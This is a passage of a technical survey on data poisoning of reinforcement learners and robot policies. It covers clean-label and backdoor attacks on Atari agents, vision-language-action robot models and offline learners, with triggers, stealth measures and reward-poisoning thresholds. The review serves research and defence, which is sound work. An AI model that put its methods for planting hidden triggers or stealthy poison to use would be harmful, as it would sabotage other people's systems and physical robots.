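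Some reinforcement learners do keep old data. A deep Q-network (DQN) stores past frames in a memory and trains on random samples from it. Poisoned frames should therefore affect training for longer in a DQN than in PPO, but Foley and colleagues tested only PPO.

### Results on two Atari games

In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks, and has four actions. The choice of action hardly mattered in the target state, since well-trained clean agents picked all four about equally often. With ε = 1/255, the attack decisively induced each of the four actions without lowering the agents' overall scores.

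Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions, was harder. In the target state, clean agents moved up and right while firing 72% of the time. They moved up and right without firing 6% of the time, left 0.10%, and down 0.05%. Their average reward was 1,696 per episode. Foley and colleagues poisoned 25% of the training data and trained ten agents for each action they wanted to induce.

| Action the attacker wanted | Probability at ε = 1/255 | Average reward | Probability at ε = 8/255 | Average reward |
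|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 1,126 | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 951 | 66% | 858 |
| Down-left | 79% | 927 | 85% | 842 |
| Up-right | 76% | 1,979 | 88% | 2,139 |

Even with the smaller perturbation, the agent went from almost never choosing "left" to choosing it three times in four. However, a targeted attack should not change the rest of the agent's behaviour, and here the reward fell by a third to a half for every action except up-right. By comparison, gradient matching on CIFAR-10 lowered the victim's accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Anyone who compared a poisoned Seaquest agent with a clean one would probably notice the difference.

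Foley and colleagues suggest that up-right did no damage because it is so close to what the agent would have done anyway. That doesn't explain why those agents scored up to 26% more than clean ones. Scores may vary a lot from one set of agents to another, in which case the individual losses are imprecise too, although all six are in the same direction.

The poisoning rate of 25% is also much higher than the 1% or less typical of gradient matching on images. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which describes the attacker as changing a very small fraction of the training data.

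A variant of the attack targets any state that shows a watermark, a pattern of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. The authors compare it to a billboard that makes a self-driving car misbehave on any road. On Breakout, they poisoned 5% of the data at ε = 8/255 and showed the watermark on 1,024 arbitrary states. The agents took the attacker's chosen action 97% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the action, averaged over four agents per action. Without the watermark, their average rewards ranged from 192 to 236, which the authors call minor drops. The watermark also worked on Seaquest, but with a larger attack and larger losses, especially when the induced action differed a lot from the one the clean agent preferred.

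The ℓ∞ bound applies to the training frames, but the watermark must be visible enough for the trained agent to react to it. This version is therefore a backdoor, though an attacker can plant it without changing the rewards.

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments, and two games are limited evidence. The authors proposed testing more Atari games, other learning algorithms and simulated walking robots. Walking robots would be an informative test because their observations contain far fewer numbers than an Atari screen, which leaves less room to hide a perturbation.

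### When the attacker cannot read the victim's parameters

Foley and colleagues also tried making the poison with a separate Breakout agent. This attack failed for all four actions, even though they poisoned 100% of the victim's training data at ε = 8/255. The victim pressed "fire" when the attacker wanted it to do nothing, moved left when the attacker wanted "fire", did nothing when the attacker wanted it to move right, and moved right when the attacker wanted it to move left. Each time, it gave the wrong action a probability of 100%.

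The round percentages suggest that each result comes from a single agent, which would make the test small. An agent that ignored the poison and settled on one of the four actions at random would miss the attacker's choice three times in four, so four misses in a row would happen about 32% of the time. An attack that succeeded half the time would miss four times in a row about 6% of the time. The experiment therefore rules out an attack about as reliable as the white-box one, but not poison that transfers occasionally.

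Foley and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The two agents may have been at different stages of training when the attacker computed the gradients, and they probably started from different random parameters. Different starting parameters can't be the full explanation, because gradient matching on CIFAR-10 succeeded about 90% of the time against networks with new random parameters. The difference in training stage seems more plausible, because a poisoned image stays in the dataset and is used again in every epoch, while a poisoned frame has to work on the parameters the victim has when it receives the frame.

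PPO's training loss may add to the problem, though Foley and colleagues don't raise this. Training always pushes a classifier's output towards the label, which is the same for every network. PPO instead makes an action more or less likely depending on whether it turned out better or worse than the agent had expected. The same frame and action can therefore produce opposite updates in two agents with different expectations, and a perturbation that aligns one agent's gradient could push the other's the wrong way.

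The authors propose making the poison with many agents at once, since using several networks had helped image poison work on an unfamiliar architecture.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a DQN while it learned to play Pong. Their attacker could change pixels by a limited amount but could not change the score, and did not know the victim's parameters. The attacker first trained an agent to lose at Pong. While the victim trained, the attacker trained a replica on the victim's observations and perturbed each new frame so that the replica would choose the losing agent's action. The victim's results soon fell below those of an undisturbed DQN and stayed there. In a separate test, more than 70% of such perturbations also affected a second network with a similar architecture that had learned from the same stored frames.

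Behzadan and Munir's perturbations only have to cause a network to make errors when it processes them, as in evasion, whereas Foley and colleagues' have to push a network's parameters in a chosen direction, which is harder on an unfamiliar network. Behzadan and Munir also measured the victim's results while they were still altering its frames, so their experiment can't separate the effects of what the agent had wrongly learned from mistakes caused by the altered frames it was seeing.

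### Choosing which updates to poison

Sun and colleagues tried to lower an agent's total reward, or to make it adopt a policy the attacker chose, without knowing the environment. Their method, the Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison, can alter observations, actions or rewards. The attacker may poison at most C of the K updates, with a maximum change of ε in each.

This ε is looser than the one for images because it limits a whole batch rather than each value. For N rewards, the size of the change is the square root of the average squared change. With N = 100 and ε = 0.1, the attacker may change every reward by 0.1 or a single reward by 1. For observations, the size is the sum of the straight-line distances between true and altered states, divided by √N. With the same N and ε, the attacker may move every state by 0.01 or a single state by 1.

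To decide when to spend the budget, Sun and colleagues introduce the stability radius of an update. This is the smallest poison that changes the resulting policy by more than some amount δ in at least one state. Updates with a small radius are the vulnerable ones. For each batch, the attacker does the following:

- trains a value network (the "adversarial critic") on the true data, to estimate how much reward the victim can expect;
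- works out the policy that the victim would learn from the clean batch;
- searches for the perturbation within ε that would do the most damage to the next policy, and works out the policy that the victim would learn from that;
- sends the poisoned batch only if the difference between the two policies is large compared with those at earlier updates, given how much of the budget is left.

The attacker looks only one update ahead. The attack always stays within the limits but may not be the best possible over the whole of training.

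The stability radius also gives the victim a guarantee. Write A for the largest advantage, meaning the most by which any action is better or worse than the policy's average in the same state. If the poison is smaller than the stability radius, a proposition in the paper implies that the expected return falls by at most

$$\frac{4\delta^2\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\delta A}{1-\gamma}$$

where δ is the change in the action probabilities, measured as total variation. With the discount factor γ = 0.99 from the experiments, the limit is about 6A for δ = 0.01, but about 416A for δ = 0.1. A small change in a policy can lead the agent into different states at every later step, and the guarantee has to allow for all of them.

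The experiments covered four learning algorithms, including PPO, and five tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run. The observations were short lists of numbers, not images. Averaged over ten random seeds, the attack reduced the agents' rewards far more than random poisoning, which sometimes helped the agent. In almost every case, it also reduced rewards more than a version with equally well-designed poison that picked which updates to poison at random, so the choice of updates matters. An attacker who could switch between poisoning observations, actions and rewards from one update to the next did significantly better than one limited to a single kind.

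The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker couldn't read the victim's parameters. This black-box attacker knows which algorithm the victim uses and trains a copy on exactly the same data, including the poison, so the copy goes through the same stages of training as the victim. The result is weak evidence that Foley and colleagues' poison failed because the two agents were at different stages of training, since the tasks here were much simpler and lowering the total reward is easier than inducing one action in one state.

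To take over a whole policy, the attack tried to make the agent "always go right" on the pole-balancing task and on a simulated moon landing. It succeeded by altering observations alone, and also by altering actions or rewards. Sun and colleagues also adapted Behzadan and Munir's approach to these learners, and it mostly failed, even with much larger perturbations and full knowledge of the victim's parameters. They explain this by the fact that such agents choose at random. A perturbation that just makes the attacker's action the most likely one, at 51%, is enough to control a DQN, which usually takes the best-rated action, but a PPO agent would still do something else 49% of the time.

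Xu and colleagues object that this attack needs more computing power than the victim's own training, and that the attacker must see a whole batch before altering any of it. That is impossible if the agent learns after every step. They also say it works only on on-policy learners, but Sun and colleagues report a successful reward attack on an algorithm that reuses old data, provided the attacker can alter each sample the victim draws from its memory. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the target policies naive. A policy such as "always go right" is indeed much simpler to teach than anything a real attacker would probably want.

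### Training the attacker on whole training runs

Few later attacks on online learners are limited to observations. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), for example, assumes an attacker who can alter both the next state and the reward. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can only attach a few extra numbers, called a message, to each observation. The message depends only on the current state and stays the same for that state throughout training. The agent still sees the true state, and the message has no effect on rewards or on what happens next.

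Lu and colleagues proved that an agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state is immune to this. In the row of five squares, a fixed coloured label on each square would make no difference to such an agent if it starts out treating all labels alike. A neural network is vulnerable because it uses the same parameters for every state, so learning about one square changes what it does on the others. On the pole-balancing task, messages from a trained attacker made updates from early in an episode work against later ones.

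Lu and colleagues searched for harmful messages by trying many slightly different attackers, training a new PPO agent from start to finish alongside each one, and moving the attacker's parameters towards the versions that did the most harm. On the pole-balancing task this took more than eight million agents, but only about two hours on four GPUs. They then stopped updating the attacker and tested it on ten new agents with different random seeds. These agents did far worse during training than agents that received random messages or zeros. When trained for a different goal, the attacker could plant a backdoor and later use the messages to steer the trained agent, for example by making a robot arm reach for the wrong circle.

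Poison can therefore work on a reinforcement learner whose parameters the attacker has never seen. Lu and colleagues' procedure resembles the many-agent attack that Foley and colleagues proposed, but it operates on a far larger scale and optimises the result of a whole training run instead of the direction of one gradient. The procedure is much easier to carry out on Lu and colleagues' tasks than on Atari, because a pole-balancing agent trains very quickly. The attacker practised on agents with the same algorithm and settings as the victims, so the experiments don't show whether the messages would work on a different kind of agent.

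The messages could take values between −2π and 2π, so they were not norm-bounded in the sense used for images. In a variant closer to ordinary observation poisoning, the attacker added to the existing numbers in the observation instead of attaching new ones. This did far more harm because the attacker could make two different states look the same.

### Noise that makes experience useless

Nobody seems to have published a test of unlearnable examples on an agent that learns from rewards. The nearest recent work concerns robots that imitate recorded demonstrations. In *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026), a method called MUTE adds noise of at most 4/255 to the camera images and changes nothing else. The noise encodes the demonstrator's next movements. In one set of simulated tasks, a robot-control model called SmolVLA succeeded on 74% of attempts after training on clean demonstrations and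 on 7% after training on the perturbed ones. Training on the same perturbed images reduced the success rate of a different model, OpenVLA, from 73% to 26%, so this poison transferred between models.

It's not obvious how to apply this method to a reinforcement learner. The noise in *Benchmarking Without Teaching* works as a shortcut because every frame comes with a correct answer, and the noise can encode that answer. A reinforcement learner's data contain the actions it tried, many of them bad, and the agent can only tell from the rewards which were worth repeating. The attacker would have to work out the good actions first, then encode them in every frame the agent sees.

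Lu and colleagues came close to this in one experiment, where they trained a friendly version of their attacker. Its messages helped agents learn faster, probably by supplying useful information about the state. An agent that came to depend on such messages might fail once they stopped, just as a classifier fails on clean images after learning from unlearnable ones. Lu and colleagues measured rewards only while the messages were present, so they did not test whether this happens.

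## Does it work on policies trained from a fixed dataset?

Behaviour cloning avoids both of the problems that probably made poison so fragile in Foley and colleagues' Atari agents. The model trains on the same recordings of an expert in every epoch, so a poisoned frame keeps coming back. The loss is also the same as for an image classifier, with the expert's action in place of the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

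Here sᵢ is a recorded observation and aᵢ is the action the expert took. Training always pushes the policy towards the recorded action, so a poisoned frame should have a similar effect on two separately trained policies. The derivation of gradient matching applies to this loss unchanged, but nobody seems to have published a test of gradient matching on a cloned policy. Researchers have instead tried pasted patches, faint noise on every frame, and rewritten actions.

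### One wrong action changes what comes next

The main difference from image classification appears after training. Mislabeling one picture doesn't change which picture a classifier gets next, but a cloned policy that takes a wrong action may end up in a state the expert never visited, where it hasn't learned what to do and is likely to make more mistakes.

Suppose a model makes an error on one input in 1,000. A classifier will then get one picture in 1,000 wrong on average, but a car that leaves the road at its first error and can't get back will spend an average of about 370 steps of a 1,000-step drive off the road. An attacker who can choose when the errors happen may therefore need only a few.

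### A red square in a driving game

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) describe their paper, *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, as the first study of clean-label backdoors in behaviour cloning. They used CarRacing, a simple driving game in which the policy sees a 96-by-96-pixel colour image and picks one of five actions: do nothing, gas, turn left, turn right or brake. The expert was a PPO agent trained for a million steps. The attacker pasted a 3-by-3-pixel red square into the top-left corner of some of the frames in which the expert pressed "gas", without changing the recorded actions.

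When the attacker poisoned 5% of the "gas" frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, the policies pressed "gas" on 96% of the frames that contained the square, compared with 31% without poisoning. Without the square, their mean reward was 839, compared with 841 for clean policies, so an ordinary driving test would not have revealed the backdoor.

Normal driving got worse only when the attacker poisoned more than 70% to 80% of the "gas" frames, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that poisoning that many frames makes training unstable. A simpler explanation is that at 100% the policy has never seen a clean frame labelled "gas", so it doesn't accelerate unless it sees the square. Availability attacks on image classifiers must poison nearly all of the data for much the same reason.

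The red square is small in ℓ0, covering 9 of 9,216 pixels, but not in ℓ∞. The paper also tested two subtler patches of the same size. One was a fixed pattern of random noise around mid-grey, which gave 80% control at the same poisoning rate and nearly 100% when the attacker poisoned 20% to 25% of the "gas" frames. The other added 40 to each colour value, out of 255. It gave 88% control in a separate comparison, against 98% for the red square, but the change is still five times the usual image bound of 8/255. The study therefore shows that a clean-label method carries over to behaviour cloning, but not that an imperceptible one does.

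Making the patch larger than about 5 by 5 pixels brought no further benefit. The share of poisoned frames mattered more than the size of the patch.

### When to show the trigger

Kalra and colleagues then limited the attacker to showing the trigger at 100 steps of each run. One attacker chose the steps at random. Another used the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, a measure of how undecided the policy is:

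$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With five actions, the entropy is 0 when the policy gives one action all the probability and about 1.61 when all five are equally likely. The second attacker showed the trigger whenever the entropy was below 0.005 and the policy was about to choose an action other than "gas". At that entropy, the policy gives one action a probability of roughly 99.9%. In such a state, perhaps a sharp bend, probably only one action is right, and accelerating instead is likely to send the car off the road. The paper's concluding discussion describes these as states of high uncertainty, but the method selects states of low uncertainty.

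The table shows mean rewards over 100 runs.

| Trigger | No attack | 100 random steps | 100 low-entropy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise patch | 858 | 842 | 577 |

Timing clearly matters, but the figure of −4,732 is hard to interpret. Its standard error is 1,179, which implies a standard deviation of almost 12,000 between runs. The game deducts 0.1 for each frame, so scores this low require episodes of tens of thousands of frames, presumably with the car stranded. A few such runs probably account for most of the average. The estimate for the noise patch, a loss of about a third, is more precise, with a standard error of 16, but the patch is a weaker trigger.

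The comparison also favours the entropy method. The expert pressed "gas" in about 46% of the frames, so accelerating was probably already right at many of the randomly chosen steps. Random steps are also scattered, which lets the policy recover after each one, whereas the entropy method can choose many steps in a row. Choosing at random among the steps where the policy would not otherwise have accelerated would have been a fairer test. The entropy method also requires more access, because the attacker has to read the policy's action probabilities while it drives.

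### Noise too faint to see

The clearest evidence on small ℓ∞ perturbations comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most learn by behaviour cloning. The MUTE noise from *Benchmarking Without Teaching* is strictly clean-label because it leaves the recorded actions unchanged.

Unlearnable examples for image classifiers can use one noise pattern per class, but a robot's "label" is a sequence of continuous movements. MUTE therefore compresses the next 50 movements into 24 numbers, z₁ to z₂₄, which preserve the current movement exactly and summarise the later ones. Each number sets the strength of a fixed pattern uⱼ of 16 by 16 pixels, and the noise is their sum:

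$$\delta = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{24}}\sum_{j=1}^{24} z_j\,u_j\right)$$

Π_ε clips every value to ±ε. MUTE repeats the result across the half of the image where existing robot models react to it least. In one experiment with ε = 8/255, a model trained on such frames had a prediction error of 0.015 on frames with the noise and 0.84 on clean frames.

The paper also adapted four poisons from image classification to robot movements. The table shows SmolVLA's success rate, in percent, on three sets of simulated tasks with ε = 4/255. The adversarial noise is the error-maximising kind from Fowl and colleagues. Autoregressive noise computes each value from its neighbours by a fixed rule, and synthetic noise uses simple patterns that differ between classes.

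| Noise in the training images | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 74 | 85 |
| Random | 56 | 55 | 75 |
| Error-minimising | 66 | 56 | 46 |
| Adversarial | 71 | 56 | 76 |
| Autoregressive | 66 | 36 | 28 |
| Synthetic | 65 | 62 | 66 |
| MUTE | 7 | 0 | 0.4 |

The image poisons did far less damage than MUTE, and on the spatial tasks they did less than random noise. Differences of 10 or 20 points between them may not mean much, because each figure comes from a single training run. Random noise of twice the size left 74% success on the spatial tasks, which suggests that the 56% in the table for the smaller noise is partly due to chance. The success rates under MUTE are too low for chance to explain.

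MUTE was less effective on two other benchmarks, where task success fell from 63% to 33% and from 78% to 17%. It also worked on a real two-armed robot. A model called π₀ handed over a cup in 90% of trials and washed a dish in 60% after training on clean demonstrations, but never succeeded at either task after training on perturbed ones. The noise covered every frame in these datasets, and the victim had no other demonstrations. Someone who controls only part of a shared dataset might achieve much less, as happened with unlearnable images.

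### Backdoors that rewrite the actions

Most other poisoning attacks on robot models from 2025 and 2026 plant backdoors by changing the recorded actions, so they are not clean-label. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction began with the word "!Imperio" and every action was the same arm position. A real robot arm trained on the data failed every time the instruction contained the word, but still succeeded about half the time without it.

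A single poisoned episode reduced success to 7% when the word was present. However, the unfamiliar word alone reduced an unpoisoned model's success to 28%, so the poison explains only part of the drop.

Getting a robot to carry out a different task chosen by the attacker is much harder than making it fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two earlier attacks achieved this only about 13% and 15% of the time with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, averaged over four models. The paper's own attack averaged 78%, but it used a visible object as the trigger and required control over how the victim trained. *BadVLA* (2025) similarly allows the attacker to change the loss function, which goes beyond data poisoning. The backdoor in *AttackVLA* (2025) replaces whole sequences of actions and uses both a visible trigger and a written one.

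Pixel bounds don't apply to joint angles or movements, so attackers who want to stay inconspicuous need other measures of size. In *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a small shift in the arm's six starting joint angles. The search for a suitable shift penalises its squared ℓ2 norm above a threshold, which discourages large shifts but does not forbid them. The attacker poisons 10% of the demonstrations and reverses the sign of every action in them.

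Reversed actions worked better than random ones, probably because they are consistent and therefore easier to learn. On a pick-and-place task, they raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 91% and also improved the model's performance when the trigger was absent.

Across five real-world tasks and five models, the robot failed in 89% to 98% of trials with the trigger. The same models failed in 3% to 21% of trials without it, so some of those failures would have happened anyway. Someone has to put the arm in the trigger position, and Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician could do it.

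Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, exploit the fact that many robot models predict a batch of movements and carry them out without looking again. An error of 1 mm per movement adds up to 5 cm over a batch of 50. A sudden offset would show up in a check of the robot's motion, so the attacker phases the drift in with the curve

$$S(\tau) = 6\tau^5 - 15\tau^4 + 10\tau^3$$

where τ runs from 0 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end. The first and second derivatives of S are zero at both ends. In place of a limit on pixel values, the paper calls for limits on the velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) that the attack adds.

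When one demonstration per task was poisoned, or about 2% of the data, showing the trained model a small red dot cut its success rate by about 93%. Without the dot, its success rate fell by roughly one percentage point.

Timing mattered here too. Showing the dot only once the gripper came within 15 cm of the object worked about as well as showing it much earlier, but 5 cm was too late for the drift to build up. The attack was also much more effective when the model produced movements in batches of four instead of one at a time, since a robot that looks again after every movement can correct its course.

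### Altering the dataset of an offline reinforcement learner

An offline reinforcement learner also trains on fixed data, but it estimates Q-values from recorded rewards. *COPA* (2022) still described it as an open problem to poison an offline dataset without tailoring the poison to the learning algorithm.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, perturb recorded transitions, including their states. They choose which ones to change using the temporal-difference error, which measures how badly the current Q-values fit a transition:

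$$e = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

They argue that a transition's influence on the trained network is roughly proportional to |e|. If εᵢ is the size of the change to transition i, the attacker maximises Σ|eᵢ|εᵢ while keeping Σεᵢ² at or below a total budget C. The solution is to make each change proportional to the error:

$$\varepsilon_i = |e_i|\,\sqrt{\frac{C}{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

With two transitions whose errors are 1 and 7, and a budget of 1, the changes are about 0.14 and 0.99. The weighted total is then 7.07, compared with 5.66 if the attacker splits the budget evenly. Because the ℓ2 bound applies to the dataset as a whole, a single transition can use up almost all of the budget. Norm-bounded images are hard to spot because each change is small, which this bound does not guarantee. The paper states that the attack evades statistical defences, but reports no detection tests.

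The table shows the average return of four offline algorithms on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, in the setting where the global budget did the most damage.

| Change to the dataset | CQL | BCQ | BEAR | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,718 | 2,984 | 2,763 | 1,779 |
| Random noise | 3,152 | 2,751 | 2,526 | 1,746 |
| Optimised direction, random transitions | 2,129 | 1,653 | 1,524 | 1,587 |
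| Optimised direction, high-error transitions, fixed size | 929 | 652 | 565 | 1,291 |
| Global budget | 681 | 522 | 411 | 1,197 |

For the first three algorithms, choosing which transitions to perturb and in what direction mattered far more than dividing up the budget. An attacker who respects a fixed bound on each transition therefore sacrifices fairly little damage. Attacks with a global budget did more damage than those with a fixed perturbation size in 27 of the paper's 28 combinations of algorithm and setting. IQL was much harder to poison than the others and lost only a third of its return.

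Gradient matching has carried over to agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next state. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, the attacker may alter the recorded next state in at most 10% of the 5,000 transitions on which the victim fine-tunes its model. The attacker first looks for a slightly wrong world model that would lead the agent to plan badly, then adjusts the recorded next states until the training gradient points towards that model. A penalty keeps the altered states about as far from the true ones as the clean model's predictions usually are.

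The network learns to predict the next state, so altering that state is more like changing a label than an image. Returns fell by 4% to 25% across 12 simulated tasks, even though the attacker knew the victim's parameters. In the worst case, a simulated running dog's return fell from 637 to 478, while a random version of the attack lowered it only to 607. The random version did more damage on two of the 12 tasks.

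### Why random corruption usually does less

If actions are continuous and the policy minimises squared error, the best prediction in each state is the average of the actions recorded there. Zero-mean random noise leaves that average unchanged, so a policy with plenty of data learns almost the same actions. Optimised perturbations reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

Large random errors can still do a lot of harm. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, a paper mainly about robust training, Pandian and Baheri (2025) added noise to recorded actions with a standard deviation of 80% of the actions' typical range, then clipped the results to valid values. Clipping shifts the average, so if valid actions run from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.6, a recorded action of 1 becomes 0.44 on average. When every trajectory had this noise, an ordinary cloned policy's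 return on a simulated running task fell to about 2,500, while the paper's robust version stayed above 10,000.

Noise in the states was much smaller, at 5% of their normal variation. On Walker2d, this noise reduced the return from about 6,500 to 4,500 as the share of corrupted trajectories rose to 100%. Shuffling the recorded next states reduced the performance of ordinary behaviour cloning by 40% to 50%. This is surprising because behaviour cloning doesn't use next states. The shuffling may also have changed which states were paired with which actions.

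Comparing optimised poison with random noise of the same size shows how much the optimisation adds. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) found that gradient-based poison distorted learned models of physical systems more than random noise of the same root-mean-square size did.

The effect of noise on a trained model is a poor guide to its effect on training. In *Benchmarking Without Teaching*, random noise of 8/255 increased the prediction error of an already trained robot model by 66%, but a model trained on images with that noise did as well as one trained on clean images. Noise of the same size that encoded the robot's movements changed the already trained model's error by only 3.8%, but a model trained on images with this noise failed every attempt.

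## How much can an attacker achieve with a bounded change to the rewards?

Attacks on rewards have no counterpart in image classification, but for simple learners, researchers have calculated how large the norm bound must be before an attack can work. The attacks discussed here try to make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen, or just a bad one, without using triggers.

### A safe threshold and an attackable one

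Zhang and colleagues study Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after every step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

where α is the learning rate and δ is the attacker's change to the reward, which can be at most Δ in either direction.

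If the attacker adds Δ to every reward, the return from any action rises by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1−γ). Subtracting Δ every time lowers it by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues proved that every other attack within the limit ends up somewhere in between. Their proof compares the victim with two imaginary learners that go through the same states and actions, one always receiving Δ too much and the other Δ too little. If all three tables start out equal, each update keeps the victim's entries between those of the other two. In the long run, therefore,

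$$|Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where Q* is the true Q-value. This requires that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

The bound gives a threshold below which an attack must fail. Let g be the action gap between the best action in a state and the one the attacker wants. The attacker can raise one Q-value by Δ/(1−γ) and lower the other by the same amount, which closes the gap by at most 2Δ/(1−γ). The agent is therefore safe if

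$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

For the threshold above which an attack can succeed, Zhang and colleagues start from the Q-values the attacker would like the agent to learn. They raise the wanted action's Q-value by Δ/(1+γ) and lower those of the other actions by the same amount. They then work out which rewards would produce these values:

$$R'(s,a) = Q'(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q'(s',a')\Big]$$

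The first term shifts by at most Δ/(1+γ) and the second by at most γ times that, so no reward changes by more than Δ. The gap closes by 2Δ/(1+γ), which is enough if

$$\Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

With an action gap of 1 and γ = 0.9, the attack must fail if Δ is below 0.05 and can succeed if Δ is above 0.95. With γ = 0.99, the thresholds are 0.005 and 0.995. If the attacker wants to change the agent's action in several states, the largest gap among those states determines both thresholds.

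Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on the task and the attacker's goal. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with two states, A and B, where staying earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 9, so the gap is 1.

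Suppose the attacker wants the agent to leave A and then stay in B. The attacker can add Δ to the rewards for moving to B and for staying there, and subtract Δ from the reward for staying in A. Leaving is then worth 9 + 10Δ and staying in A is worth 10 − 10Δ, so the attack works when Δ exceeds 0.05.

If the attacker wants the agent to keep moving back and forth, Δ has to exceed 0.5, which is ten times the previous threshold for the same gap and discount factor. Making B more attractive to an agent in A also makes the agent less willing to leave B, so the attacker has to make moving earn more reward than staying.

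### Bumping into the wall

For the row of five squares, where the attacker wants the agent to bump into the wall at the left end, Zhang and colleagues report thresholds of 0.0069 and 0.132. These correspond to an action gap of 0.139, which is the gap at the left end if the last move into the goal also carries a penalty of 0.1.

In this example, the change the attacker needs is close to the upper threshold. The attacker can raise the reward for bumping at every future step, but can lower only four rewards on the trip to the goal, because the trip takes four moves. Bumping forever is worth 10Δ − 1 and the trip is worth 0.385 − 3.44Δ, so bumping is worth more once Δ exceeds about 0.103.

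The attacks in the paper also worked at Δ = 0.1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that their thresholds are not tight. The upper threshold is indeed not tight, but the success at 0.1 might not have lasted. The simulated agent starts next to the goal, so in the 100,000 steps of each run it may have visited the left end too rarely to learn the values of its actions there. Its learning rate also stayed at 0.9, although the theorems require it to shrink.

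### Adaptive attacks are faster

The attack behind the upper threshold is non-adaptive, meaning the change to a reward depends only on the agent's current state, action and next state. An adaptive attacker also uses what the agent has learned so far, so it must read the agent's Q-table at every step.

Zhang and colleagues score an attack by the number of steps at which the agent's policy still differs from the target. The non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2 took 9,430 steps on average. The attacker probably spent most of those steps waiting for the agent to reach the left end, because it can't teach the agent to bump into the wall until the agent gets there. An agent that moves left at random one step in 20 and otherwise moves right needs about 8,000 steps to reach the left end by chance.

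An adaptive attack with Δ = 1 took only 30 steps. It first made moving left look attractive, which led the agent to the wall, then taught it to bump into the wall, and finally taught it to move right on the remaining squares. A version improved with deep reinforcement learning took 13 steps.

These figures aren't a fair comparison, because the adaptive attacker could make changes five times as large. Another experiment gave every attack the same limit, Δ = 2, on rows of 3 to 12 squares. The time needed by the best non-adaptive attack grew exponentially with the length of the row, while the time needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones. Their speed therefore depends on large changes, and a change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal.

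### How a large action gap protects the agent

A large action gap gives the victim a guarantee that has no counterpart in the image attacks discussed earlier. The safe threshold holds for every attack within the limit, even one that changes every reward throughout training. It depends only on the task, so someone who knows the task can calculate it before training starts. The closest result for images is that gradient matching succeeds less often on pictures that clean models classify reliably, but this is only a tendency, and measuring it requires training models first.

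Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is much better than the others. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise the threshold tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's Δ stays the same. The gap between the best action and the others therefore has to be large relative to the range of the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 1/(1−γ), for a choice between earning 1 forever and earning 0 forever. The safe threshold is then 0.5, or half the range. Both the gap and the threshold are much smaller when the agent can undo a mistake on the next step.

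The guarantee that the agent will learn the best action everywhere depends on the smallest gap in the task, which is often close to zero. In Foley and colleagues' target state in Breakout, for example, clean agents chose all four actions about equally often, so the actions probably differed little in value. The theorem also applies only to agents that keep a separate table entry for each state and action, not to neural networks.

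### When altered rewards must look normal

Zhang and colleagues' attacker may push a reward outside the environment's normal range. Rangi and colleagues study attacks in which every altered reward must stay between 0 and 1, like the true rewards. They also want the total change to grow more slowly than the number of training episodes, T.

Their attacker keeps the total change to the rewards small by never altering the reward for an action it wants the agent to take. Once the attack has worked, the agent takes those actions in almost every episode, so even a small bonus would add up to a large change. A bonus of 0.1 in each of a million episodes totals 100,000. Penalties for other actions add less and less to the total over time, because a good learner stops trying actions that look bad.

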